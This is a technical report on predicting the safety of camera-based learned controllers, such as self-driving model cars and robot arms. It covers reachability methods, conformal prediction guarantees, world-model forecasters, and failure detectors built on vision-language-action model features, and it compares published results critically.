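# Predicting the safety of learned controllers from camera images: generalisation and assurance

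## What it means to predict safety from camera images

A Donkey Car is a model car that steers itself by camera, and researchers use it as a cheap test bed for learned control. A neural network takes the camera images and outputs steering and throttle commands without first estimating the car's position or speed. Engineers call such a network an end-to-end controller because it maps sensor data directly to actions. Drones and robot arms can use the same design. With it, engineers don't have to write separate modules for state estimation and planning, but they also lose the quantities, especially position and speed, that a safety analysis would normally use. One response is to leave the controller unchanged and train a second model, a safety predictor, which takes the same images and estimates whether the car is about to leave the track.

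Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, built a predictor of this kind for a Donkey Car on an indoor track about 20 metres long. An overhead camera followed a coloured marker on the car, and every frame in which the car strayed too far from the centre line was labelled unsafe. These labels were used only for training and testing. In normal use, the predictor has only the car's own view, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, from which to predict safety over the next few seconds.

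According to Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, camera images can reveal a fair amount about whether a system will stay safe. The current image shows how close a car is to the edge, and recent images add its speed and direction. The controller's commands also matter, because a car halfway through a bend is less likely to get round if its steering angle has not changed. Some hazards do not appear in images. The paper gives the example of an aircraft whose structural integrity depends on stresses inside its components.

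### The closed loop

At each time step the car is in some state x, here its pose and velocity. The camera turns the state into an image, y = o(x), and the controller turns the image into an action, u = h(y). The action and the car's physics determine the next state, f(x, u). A safety property φ assigns 1 to every safe state and 0 to every unsafe one; for the Donkey Car in the 2025 article, φ is 1 while the car keeps to the right-hand lane. The controller h is known and fixed. The observation model o and the dynamics f are unknown, because nobody has written down equations for how the tyres grip the floor or how a lamp's reflection reaches the lens. The predictor has to use the last m images to estimate φ(xₜ₊ₖ), the car's safety k steps ahead, where k is called the horizon.

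One image does not fix the state. A still from just before a bend can look the same at walking pace and at full speed, and perhaps only the slow car will get round. Several images narrow down the speed but may still leave open the friction of the floor or whatever lies outside the frame. Mao and colleagues therefore treat the state as a draw from a belief distribution, meaning the spread of states that fit the images, each with its own likelihood. Some of those states lead to a safe future and others do not, so the quantity to estimate is a probability:

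P(φ(xₜ₊ₖ) = 1 | yₜ₋ₘ₊₁, …, yₜ)

If the states that lead to safety have a combined probability of 0.7, the chance of safety is 0.7. This holds even if the car's mechanics are perfectly repeatable, because the uncertainty comes from what the images don't show. Noise in the motors and the camera adds to that uncertainty.

The formula concerns safety at a single instant. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) introduced the problem by asking how likely a racing car is to stay within the track's bounds for five seconds. Under the formula, a car that runs off after two seconds and is back by the fifth counts as safe, even though it did not stay on the track. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) avoid this difficulty by labelling whole runs. A drone's flight through a field of obstacles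 is a failure if it hits anything at any point, and the predictor succeeds if it raises an alarm before the crash.

### Methods that need the state

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is an established method for deciding which states are safe. It starts with a margin ℓ(x), which is positive in safe states and zero or below in unsafe ones. For each state it computes a value V(x), the smallest margin the system will reach over the horizon if it takes the best possible actions. If V(x) is positive, some sequence of actions keeps the system safe over that horizon. Computing V means solving a partial differential equation whose complexity grows exponentially with the number of state variables (*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, 2026). *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the limit for grid-based solvers at about six variables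 on standard hardware. A grid with 100 points along each of six axes already has a trillion points, and a 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, far too many for each to be a grid axis.

Control barrier functions take less computation. Such a function is positive inside a safe region of the state space, and a filter corrects any action that would make its value fall toward zero too fast. But *V-MORALS* (2026) notes that even versions learned from data assume a low-dimensional state.

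*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that, for a robot moving among obstacles, each value function also holds for only one environment, because the obstacles are part of the definition of the unsafe set. Farid and colleagues add that these methods typically need an explicit description of the uncertainty, such as a bound on actuation noise or a minimum distance between obstacles, and that real environments seldom allow one. V(x) also assumes the best possible actions, whereas a safety predictor has to judge the controller in use, which may well crash from a state where a better controller would have avoided it.

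Reachability can work with images or other large inputs. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained a neural network to approximate the value function for a racing car from more than 16,000 input dimensions, and the resulting safety filter worked on unseen tracks and on a physical car. However, such work gives up the proof of safety. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* reports filters that kept the system safe in every trial of two case studies, but still warns that the exact function's guarantee does not automatically carry over to a learned approximation.

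### Labels, chances and intervals

A safety predictor can give its answer in three forms. A safety label is a yes or no. A safety chance is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.83. An interval puts a margin of error c on either side of the chance, so with c = 0.09 the answer becomes 0.74 to 0.92. The interval comes with a claim that the true chance lies inside it at least 95% of the time, or at another rate the designer picks.

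A safety label usually comes from applying a threshold to a probability. In the 2026 study, Mao and colleagues label a future state safe when its probability of being safe is 0.5 or more. This discards information, since 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, and the loss can be severe when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which an observation and a hidden disturbance each take a random value between −1 and 1. The system fails when their sum reaches 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. No observation makes failure more likely than success, so the predictor with the fewest errors always outputs "safe". It is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure. Predicting the probability of failure would work better on the same data. That probability is half the observation whenever the observation is positive, so an observation of 0.9 means a 45% risk, and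 a designer could set the alarm to trigger well below 50%.

### Counting errors

A predictor can make two kinds of error. It can call an unsafe outcome safe, which is a missed hazard, or call a safe outcome unsafe, which is a false alarm. The rest of this report uses these two terms because the meaning of "false positive" varies between papers. Mao and colleagues count "safe" as the positive class, so their "false positive" is a missed hazard. Farid and colleagues count failure as the positive class, so their "false positive" is a false alarm and their "false negative" is a missed hazard.

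Suppose a predictor classifies 100 moments, of which 80 turn out safe and 20 unsafe. It labels 5 of the unsafe moments safe and 8 of the safe moments unsafe. The missed-hazard rate is 5/20, or 25%, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%.

The F1 score combines both kinds of error into one number. It is the number of correct predictions of the positive class, divided by the sum of that number and half of all the errors. With "safe" as the positive class, this gives 72 / (72 + 6.5) = 0.92. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the same predictor gets 15 / (15 + 6.5) = 0.70. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which class is positive. In the 2025 article by Mao and colleagues, the best predictor for a simulated racing car has an F1 score of 94.6% at 60 steps ahead but misses 18.2% of the hazards.

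AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher predicted chance of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. If three safe moments have predicted chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unsafe ones have 0.6 and 0.2, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. On ordinary drives, the 2026 Donkey Car predictor reached 0.986 at 5 steps ahead and 0.897 at 50 using a single image, which therefore holds a good deal of evidence about safety, though less for the more distant future.

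AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted chance of safety leaves it unchanged, even though the halved values are no longer correct as probabilities. The Brier score does change, because it is the mean squared difference between the predicted chance and the outcome, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Lower is better. For the five moments above, it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.162. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

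Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It sorts predictions into bins by their value, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of safe outcomes in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose 60 predictions average 0.90, and 48 of those moments (80%) turn out safe. Another 40 predictions average 0.30, and 14 of those moments (35%) turn out safe. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A predictor can have a low ECE without being useful. If 80% of all moments are safe, a model that always outputs 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but its predictions don't distinguish safe moments from unsafe ones.

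Per-moment and per-run error rates are not comparable. The Donkey Car studies score individual moments, while Farid and colleagues score whole runs and count a successful run as a false alarm if it contains a mistaken alarm at any step. If steps were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of successful runs lasting 100 steps. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring steps are far from independent.

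### Split conformal prediction

Unlike these measures, split conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next run, and it is used throughout work on safety prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the method. The designer takes a trained model, computes a score on each of n held-out calibration examples, and uses as the threshold the score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the designer will accept.

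A driving alarm, for example, might be calibrated on 99 runs in which the car left the track, none of them from the training data. For each run, we record the lowest safety chance that the predictor gave before the car left. With α = 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 values. If that value is 0.62, the alarm sounds whenever the safety chance is 0.62 or less. If nothing distinguishes a new failed run from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. In 95 of the 100 cases, the score is at or below the threshold, and the alarm sounds before the car leaves the track. In general, with n calibration runs, the success rate is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here is between 95% and 96%.

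The argument does not depend on the quality of the predictor, but a bad predictor causes more false alarms. If its outputs were pure noise, the same threshold would set off the alarm in about 95% of safe runs too. The method also needs at least 19 failed runs. With fewer, the required rank is larger than the number of failed runs, and the only option is a permanent alarm.

The 95% promise is also an average over both situations and calibration sets. If one failure in twenty happens at night and the predictor misses all of those, the 95% can still hold. The true success rate also depends on which 99 runs are used for calibration. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, it varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Farid and colleagues object to averaging over calibration sets because an engineer typically has one dataset and wants a bound that holds for it, so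 they derive a different type of error bound.

The guarantee requires the condition "if nothing distinguishes it from them", which is called exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines this as the condition that reordering the data points, including the new one, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Ninety-nine runs in daylight and one at dusk are not exchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that, in practice, the calibration scores must represent the scores that the system will meet in use. The training data do not have to be representative in this way. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that it is enough for them to be independent of the calibration data and the new case, so a team may train in simulation as long as it calibrates on the real track.

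Video frames should not be treated as independent data points, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and their order matters. Farid and colleagues therefore treat each run as one data point. Mao and colleagues had 25 ordinary drives of about 750 frames each and split the data by whole drives, so that no test frame had a near-copy in the training set. They set aside 16% of the data for calibration, which is about 3,000 frames but only four drives.

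### Five meanings of "new scene"

Papers often claim that a predictor works in "new" or "unseen" scenes, but these words cover at least five situations. The mildest is a new run in a known place. In the 2026 Donkey Car study, for example, the held-out drives were new runs on the same track under the same lighting. Calibration runs from that track can be exchangeable with the next run there.

Predicting safety in a new environment from the same distribution is harder. Farid and colleagues place obstacles at random, train on thousands of these layouts, and test on new layouts generated the same way. Each environment is now one data point, so a thousand runs through one layout would count as a single example. Statistical guarantees are still possible, provided the new environment comes from the same distribution.

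A corrupted image or actuator changes the loop while the place stays the same. In the notation above, darkness or blur replaces o with o′, and a steering bias or processing delay replaces f with f′. Darkness cut the Donkey Car predictor's AUROC at 50 steps ahead from 0.897 to 0.547, where 0.5 is chance. Actuator faults can take time to show. In *Shift & Drift* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, noise that persisted from one moment to the next made a car driven by one learned planner slide away from the lane centre over several seconds before it crossed into oncoming traffic.

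A new task changes φ. If a robot arm that learned to lift mugs has to pour from them, a spill becomes a failure, but the old labels do not record spills. The problem is worse for vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn images and a written instruction into robot actions, because every new instruction can be a new task. Mao and colleagues point out that these models can also fail in a way specific to them, by taking an action that does not match the instruction.

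A new kind of place contains things that were missing from the training data or appeared there in only one form. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tests driving models in altered versions of scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Several models treated parked cars as facing the simulator's usual direction, whichever way the cars actually faced, and the models failed to avoid construction sites when familiar cues were removed. These situations can also combine. In *Shift & Drift*, planners that already struggled in unfamiliar surroundings did even worse when actuation noise was added. Calibration runs from the old places are not exchangeable with such scenes, so a threshold's 95% guarantee from those places no longer holds.

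## Forecasting future safety with a learned world model

A safety predictor can be monolithic or composite. A monolithic predictor is a single network that maps images directly to "safe" or "unsafe". A composite predictor first forecasts what the camera will show, usually in compressed form, and then judges the forecast. Mao and colleagues compared the two designs in 2023 and found that monolithic predictors did better, although they had expected forecasting to help at long horizons. In 2025, with newer networks and a physical car, Mao and colleagues reported the opposite, though their scores only partly support this.

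### Encoder, forecaster and evaluator

The composite predictor has three parts. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state of 32 numbers, compared with the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 greyscale image. A forecaster takes the latent states of the last m images, along with the controller's actions, and outputs latent states up to step k. In the 2023 experiments, m was 15 for a racing car and 5 for a cart pole, a cart that balances a pole. An evaluator then labels the forecast safe or unsafe. The encoder and forecaster form a world model, which stands in for the unknown camera model o and dynamics f. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a controller can train largely inside such a model instead of in the real world.

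The 2023 evaluator worked on images, so a decoder had to turn the forecast latent state into a picture. The 2025 version adds an evaluator that takes latent states directly. Mao and colleagues also tried forecasting the future image without a latent state, and this failed badly. On the cart pole, the F1 score and the missed-hazard rate were both zero for forecasts six or more steps ahead, so the predictor never output "safe" at those horizons.

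The simplest monolithic predictor is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a standard image classifier, which takes one image. Others pass a sequence of latent states to an LSTM, which processes them step by step and keeps a memory, or to a Transformer, which compares all the steps with one another. These networks also use an encoder, but they output a label without forecasting anything. A monolithic predictor needs complete retraining for each new horizon. A network that outputs the time until the first violation would avoid this, but the versions the team tried performed poorly.

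### Training in stages

The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder. In 2023, its loss had three terms:

L = L_recon + λ₁ L_latent + λ₂ L_safety

L_recon is the mean squared difference between an image and its reconstruction. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent states instead of a single point, and L_latent penalises distributions that are far from a fixed reference distribution. Similar images then tend to get similar latent states, so a small forecasting error is less likely to produce a nonsensical image.

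L_safety is included because reconstruction error weights all pixels equally, while only a few of them may show whether the car is still on the track. The evaluator classifies the reconstructed image, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Mao and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 4,096, the number of pixels. The safety term did not improve accuracy, which was 96.7% with it and 96.8% without it on the racing car, and 97.2% with it and 97.6% without it on the cart pole. The 2025 formula for the loss has only the first two terms, although the list of settings still includes a weight for the third.

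The team trains the autoencoder first, for up to 500 passes through the data. It then encodes the recorded drives and trains the forecaster to predict the latent states of the images that came next, using mean squared error as the loss. This loss gives no extra weight to errors at the edge of the track over errors in the scenery. The team trains the evaluator separately, on labelled examples.

The share of unsafe examples changes with the horizon, so the team resamples the training data, with replacement, until half the examples are safe and half unsafe. Otherwise a network could do well by nearly always choosing the more common label. But resampling distorts the probabilities. Suppose 90% of real outcomes are safe, and a certain kind of image comes before safe and unsafe outcomes equally often in the balanced data. The network learns to score such images 0.5, yet in real use the car stays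 safe after 90% of them. The raw score therefore can't be used as a probability of safety until the team calibrates it.

### Results on three testbeds

The racing car and cart pole are simulations from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, and the third testbed is the Donkey Car. The racing car is safe while it is on the track surface. The cart pole is safe while the pole is within 6 degrees of vertical, although it can swing as far as 48 degrees. The Donkey Car, as before, has to keep to the right-hand lane. Mao and colleagues collected 240,000 training examples for the racing car and 60,000 each for calibration, validation and testing. For the cart pole, they collected 90,000 for each of the four sets. They chose simulators over recordings of real traffic because a predictor has to learn from many safety violations, which are rare in real recordings.

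The table gives their F1 scores in per cent, with "safe" as the positive class. BiLSTM is an LSTM that also processes the sequence backwards during training. The VQ-Transformer uses a different encoder, which represents each image with entries from a learned codebook instead of continuous values.

| Predictor | Racing car, k = 60 | k = 120 | k = 180 | Cart pole, k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 | Donkey Car, k = 30 | k = 60 | k = 90 |
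|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic CNN | 88.0 | 79.5 | 73.8 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| Monolithic LSTM | 87.9 | 80.5 | 75.0 | 98.3 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 79.9 | 69.9 |
| Monolithic BiLSTM | 86.9 | 80.2 | 75.1 | 98.6 | 91.4 | 86.8 | 83.7 | 78.7 | 72.3 |
| Monolithic Transformer | 87.3 | 80.9 | 74.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 | 77.8 | 73.3 |
| Composite LSTM | 86.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 82.7 | 76.2 |
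| Composite BiLSTM | 90.2 | 78.9 | 61.5 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 76.7 |
| Composite Transformer | 83.8 | 76.6 | 70.2 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| Composite VQ-Transformer | 94.6 | 89.4 | 79.0 | 98.7 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 83.7 | 77.2 |

At 180 steps on the racing car, the VQ-Transformer is about four points ahead of the best monolithic network, but the other three composites score below all four monolithic ones. The composite Transformer ties with the monolithic CNN at the longest horizon on the cart pole, and the VQ-Transformer ties with the CNN at both 60 and 90 steps on the Donkey Car. These ties are exact to two decimal places, which is surprising for such different networks, and the article does not explain them. The CNN is also the simplest predictor in the table, and its input is a single image, which contains no direct evidence of speed.

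Averaging the four scores in each family gives similar results. At the longest horizons, the composites are 3.5 points behind on the racing car, 0.8 ahead on the cart pole and 3.0 ahead on the Donkey Car. Forecasting may help, but the gain depends heavily on the testbed and the network.

Mao and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to attention, which a Transformer uses to compare time steps, but the plain composite Transformer scores below the composite LSTM at every Donkey Car horizon. On the racing car, switching the Transformer to the codebook encoder raises its score by 9 to 13 points, so the encoder probably accounts for most of the improvement there. On the cart pole at 30 steps, the same switch lowers the score by 7 points.

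The 2023 results favoured the monolithic design much more clearly. On the racing car at 200 steps, a monolithic LSTM scored 72.3%, while composites with an LSTM forecaster scored 35.9% or 60.2%, depending on the evaluator. The team had also balanced that test set, so a predictor that always output "safe" would have scored 66.7%. Mao and colleagues attributed the composites' lower scores to the difficulty of learning how latent states evolve over long periods. In 2025 they used the same difficulty to explain why monolithic predictors do worse, so it can't settle which design is better.

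The predictors also miss many hazards. At the longest horizons in the 2025 experiments, they called between 28% and 54% of unsafe futures safe. The VQ-Transformer had the lowest rate, on the cart pole, and the monolithic CNN had the highest, on the racing car. On the racing car at 180 steps, the composites missed 34% to 36% of hazards, compared with 43% to 54% for the monolithic networks. But some composites achieved this by predicting "unsafe" more often overall. The composite BiLSTM missed 34% and its monolithic counterpart 45%, yet the composite's F1 score was almost 14 points lower. If half the test examples were unsafe, these figures would imply false-alarm rates of about 40% for the composite and 13% for the monolithic version. On the Donkey Car at 90 steps, even the best of the eight predictors missed 37% of hazards.

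### How forecast errors grow

When a forecaster uses its own output as the next input, it carries every error forward. If each step enlarged the existing error by 2%, the error would be 3.3 times as large after 60 steps and 35 times as large after 180. In addition, when the images are consistent with several futures, a squared-error training loss is lowest for their average. A car that might leave the track on either the left or the right could therefore be forecast to end up near the middle.

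The evaluator then has to assess forecast images that differ from its training images. In the 2023 study, the forecasts were distorted and sometimes had inverted colours. The team wrote one evaluator for the racing car by hand. It crops the area around the car, which always appears in the same place, and uses the average brightness to determine whether the car is on the track. A separate check on the whole image detects inverted colours. For another evaluator, the team randomly changed the brightness of the training images, inverted some of them and added blur.

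Mao and colleagues later measured the effect of distortion by hand-labelling 500 badly distorted forecasts for each testbed. For the racing car, the image evaluator missed 0.4% of hazards on real images but 52.8% on the distorted forecasts, while an evaluator of latent states missed 30.8%. For the Donkey Car, the image evaluator's miss rate rose from 2.7% to 18.3%. Adapting the evaluator during use, without new labels, reduced these errors. Since the evaluators make few errors on real images, most mistakes at long horizons must come from the forecast or from futures that the past images do not determine.

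### The cost of labels

A simulator tracks the car's position and can label every image automatically. For the Donkey Car in the 2025 experiments, people labelled over 10,000 images in roughly 5 to 10 hours, including corrections, or about 2 to 4 seconds per image. At that speed, labelling the 420,000 racing-car examples would take 210 to 420 hours. An overhead camera can replace manual labelling for a car on an indoor track, as in the 2026 Donkey Car study, but would be hard to install over a public road.

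Unsafe examples are the hardest to collect because recording them means letting a real machine fail. Mao and colleagues suggest transferring what a predictor learns in simulation, or generating artificial images of failures, but they have not tested either idea. More labels would not help with hazards that are not visible in the images, such as the aircraft stresses mentioned earlier. The labels also describe one state at a time, so the predictors cannot learn a rule about a sequence, such as "stop before entering the crossing".

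### Changing the safety rule

Each of these predictors learns a single safety rule, so a new rule requires relabelling the images and retraining the evaluator. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a monitor that estimates seven quantities from images, such as the clearance in front and the margin to a speed limit, instead of predicting whether a particular rule is met. Each quantity is zero or more when its condition holds.

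The operator then writes the rule as a formula. The value of "the front has been clear throughout the last 16 steps" is the minimum front clearance over those steps, and the value of "the front has been clear at some point" is the maximum. Two conditions joined with "and" take the smaller of their values, and two joined with "or" take the larger. The rule holds if the formula's value is zero or more.

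Hoxha and colleagues built two monitors. The rolling monitor estimates the current values of the seven quantities at every step and stores them, so it can evaluate any formula about the recent past that uses these quantities. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the minimum and maximum of each quantity over five time windows, giving 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 numbers that the operator can combine with "and" and "or". Taking minimums and maximums never enlarges the largest error, so if every estimate is within 0.5 of the truth, the final number is too. A single conformal margin that covers the largest error therefore holds for every formula at once, and the operator can recompute a tighter margin for one formula from stored errors.

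In a simulated pedestrian crossing, with a 90% target, the semantic-basis monitor had a margin of 0.56 for front clearance over the last 16 steps. The rolling monitor, which has to allow for the worst error in 17 separate estimates, had a margin of 2.25. Looking back only one step, the rolling monitor did better, with a smaller margin of 0.21 against 0.33.

The team repeated the test on 567 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real traffic. The monitors worked from small bird's-eye drawings of the traffic, not from camera images. Both met the 90% target, but a monitor can meet this target and still miss many hazards when violations are rare. Traffic broke one of the rules at 4% of moments, and the semantic-basis monitor certified 31.9% of those moments as safe. These errors make up only about 1.3% of all moments, well within the 10% allowance. A stricter calibration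 that covers every moment of a scene at once removed them, but the share of moments that the monitor could certify as safe fell from 85% to 52%.

This flexibility has limits. Training and calibration require true distances and speeds, which are harder to obtain than yes-or-no labels, and a rule about a quantity outside the seven requires new training. Hoxha and colleagues restrict the formulas to the past and present so that their monitors need no forecast. A designer would have to add a forecaster to predict whether the rule will still hold in five seconds.

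### Pretrained models and physical reasoning

A world model trained on one car and one track is also specific to them. Sharing a predictor between controllers seems to reduce its performance only slightly, at least in simulation. In 2023, Mao and colleagues trained some predictors on recordings from several controllers, with the actions as an additional input. The monolithic LSTM for the racing car had an F1 score of 69.7% at 200 steps when trained this way, compared with 72.3% when trained on a single controller.

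Pretrained models could further reduce the need for task-specific data. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a safety predictor for several kinds of robot that keeps a pretrained image encoder unchanged and learns a world model on top of it. The paper bases this design on DINO-WM, an earlier world model that could plan without task-specific training. *WAtcher* (2026) describes two related systems for robot arms. ContactGuard forecasts the visual result of planned movements and aborts them before contact if a failure detector flags the forecast. FOREWARN uses a vision-language model, a pretrained network that handles images and text, to check the predicted outcomes of several plans.

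Such models may be too slow. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* cites a planning time of 16 seconds per action with latent states, and about four minutes with a generative system based on the Cosmos world model. A moving car cannot wait several seconds for a safety prediction, although a safety predictor needs less time than a planner because it checks one course of action instead of searching through many.

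*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi et al., 2026) uses a pretrained vision-language model without further training. Its main example is a ceiling fixture that has come partly loose above a robot's path. The floor below is clear, so a robot that considers only the current positions of obstacles will keep walking. The vision-language model receives a short video and measurements of the object's motion. It identifies the fixture as loose and predicts that the fixture will fall within a given time interval, such as the next eight seconds. A hand-written model of falling objects then computes up to 17 possible falls, each starting at a different time. The system adds a conformal margin for errors in the predicted positions and checks whether the robot could still brake without entering the area where the fixture may land. If necessary, it changes the robot's command.

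Because this design uses distances to determine what is safe, it doesn't need an evaluator trained on safety labels. It still needs calibration data, for which the team used 1,000 recorded trajectories.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on a simulated four-legged robot with falling fixtures, collapsing stacks and toppling dominoes. The robot avoided collisions in 99.3% of 150 episodes, compared with 43.3% for a safety filter with the same braking manoeuvre but no prediction. In one trial, the robot began braking 2.9 seconds before the fixture came loose. Removing the conformal margin reduced the number of safe episodes only from 149 to 148.

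The comparison shows the value of anticipating the fall, but it was a hard test for the filter without prediction, which registered an object as an obstacle only once its lowest point had dropped to 0.55 metres above the floor, leaving little time to brake. An episode also counted as safe if the robot stopped and never reached its goal. The method assumes that the robot's actions do not affect the objects, so it does not cover a robot that knocks over a stack itself. People also have to list the relevant objects and their sizes in advance, and the safety claim covers only those objects.

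## Predicting failure from a controller's internal features

A safety predictor can reuse the controller's encoder if that encoder is good. To choose an action, a vision-language-action model (VLA) compresses the camera images and the written instruction into features, which are the numbers in its inner layers. These features may show that a run is going wrong, and so may the planned actions. Detectors that use such signals can be very small, and some take less than a millisecond per step. But they need access to the controller's internal features, or at least to its full plans, whereas a world model needs only images and executed actions.

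Most of this work is on robot arms, and the labels record whether the robot completed its task. Error rates therefore usually refer to whole runs rather than single moments.

### Features, plans and distances

A probe is a small network that takes another network's features as input. *SAFE* (2025) trained one on the last-layer features of three VLAs: OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST. The idea came from a plot of π₀-FAST's features, in which features from failing runs clustered in one region regardless of the task. When the robot dropped a pot halfway through a run, its features moved into that region.

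The probe, also called SAFE, outputs a failure score at every step. One version is an LSTM whose score lies between 0 and 1. The other is a simple feedforward network (an MLP) that scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so the total can only rise. Training requires both successful and failed runs but only one label per run, so every step of a failed run counts as a failure, even steps when the robot was still doing well. The alarm threshold at each step is the average score of successful runs at that step plus a conformal margin.

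Averaged over four simulated test settings, the MLP version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on tasks missing from its training data and 0.81 on familiar ones. The best alternative on unseen tasks, which compared distances to stored features of failed and successful runs, reached 0.74. For π₀, however, sampling several plans and measuring how much their gripper commands varied worked slightly better than either version.

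Disagreement between successive plans can signal failure, and measuring it requires no access to the controller's features. Many controllers plan a short sequence of actions, execute the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. For example, a controller that plans 16 steps and executes 8 makes two plans for each of the next 8 steps. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called Sentinel, first published in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), that compares the overlapping parts. Two single plans can differ for harmless reasons, such as when the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, so Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time and measures the distance between the two distributions. It adds up these distances over the run and triggers an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the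 totals from successful runs, so it needs no failed runs.

A robot that stands still, or confidently puts an object in the wrong place, can make consistent plans. In simulated tests dominated by such failures, the plan comparison caught only 44% of them. Sentinel also sends the video so far to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress, which raised the figure to 93%. The model took 14 seconds on average to reply, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something. On a real chair-pushing task, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs, but its threshold came from only 10 successful runs, too few for a conformal guarantee at the 5% level.

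Sampling many plans slows down a large VLA. *SAFE* reports that taking ten samples instead of one made π₀ about 1.5 times slower and π₀-FAST 2.2 times slower. Comparing plans also gave inconsistent results on unseen tasks. Its AUROC was 0.85 for π₀-FAST, the best of any method, but 0.48 for π₀, no better than chance. The method does not work with OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid both failed runs and repeated sampling. They pass the VLA's fine-tuning data through the model once and record the mean μ and covariance Σ of its last-layer features. During a run, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of the current features f from this data:

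(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This measures distance relative to the spread of the data. For a single feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 3² = 9. These VLAs produce actions by gradually refining random noise. That noise also affects the features, so the detector uses the same noise sample every time. Its reference is the data used to train the VLA on the task rather than a log of the VLA's successful runs, although setting the threshold still takes calibration runs.

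A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one, so Seligmann and colleagues add a plan comparison and trigger an alarm if either it or the feature distance is too high. The comparison needs little compute because it uses one plan per step, and it smooths the disagreement between plans over time. On a real block task with the VLA π₀.₅, the plan comparison had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.95 (1 is perfect), and the feature distance had 0.73. On a drawer task with another VLA, X-VLA, the feature distance did better, with 0.90 to the plan comparison's 0.83. The combined detector scored 0.81 on the block task and 0.91 on the drawer task. It usually does not beat the better of its two parts, but a designer may not know in advance which part that will be.

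### Labelling the moment of failure

If a robot works normally for ten seconds and then drops a cup, SAFE's training labels mark all ten seconds as failure. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) regard this as label noise. In their data, people mark when the robot first clearly departs from its task, and only the steps from then on count as failing. To save labour, they first train the detector on automatic scores for inconsistent plans and movement size. They then ask for human labels on only the 15% of runs where the detector is least certain.

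The table gives the detectors' AUROC scores on unseen tasks. The whole-run score measures how well a detector separates failed runs from successful ones, and the per-step score measures how well it separates failing moments from normal ones.

| Detector | π₀, whole run | π₀, per step | π₀-FAST, whole run | π₀-FAST, per step | OpenVLA, whole run | OpenVLA, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.819 | 0.545 | 0.647 |
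| SAFE, LSTM | 0.632 | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.652 | 0.572 | 0.677 |
| FailureSpot, MLP | 0.818 | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.858 | 0.503 | 0.630 |
| FailureSpot, LSTM | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.783 | 0.844 | 0.561 | 0.665 |

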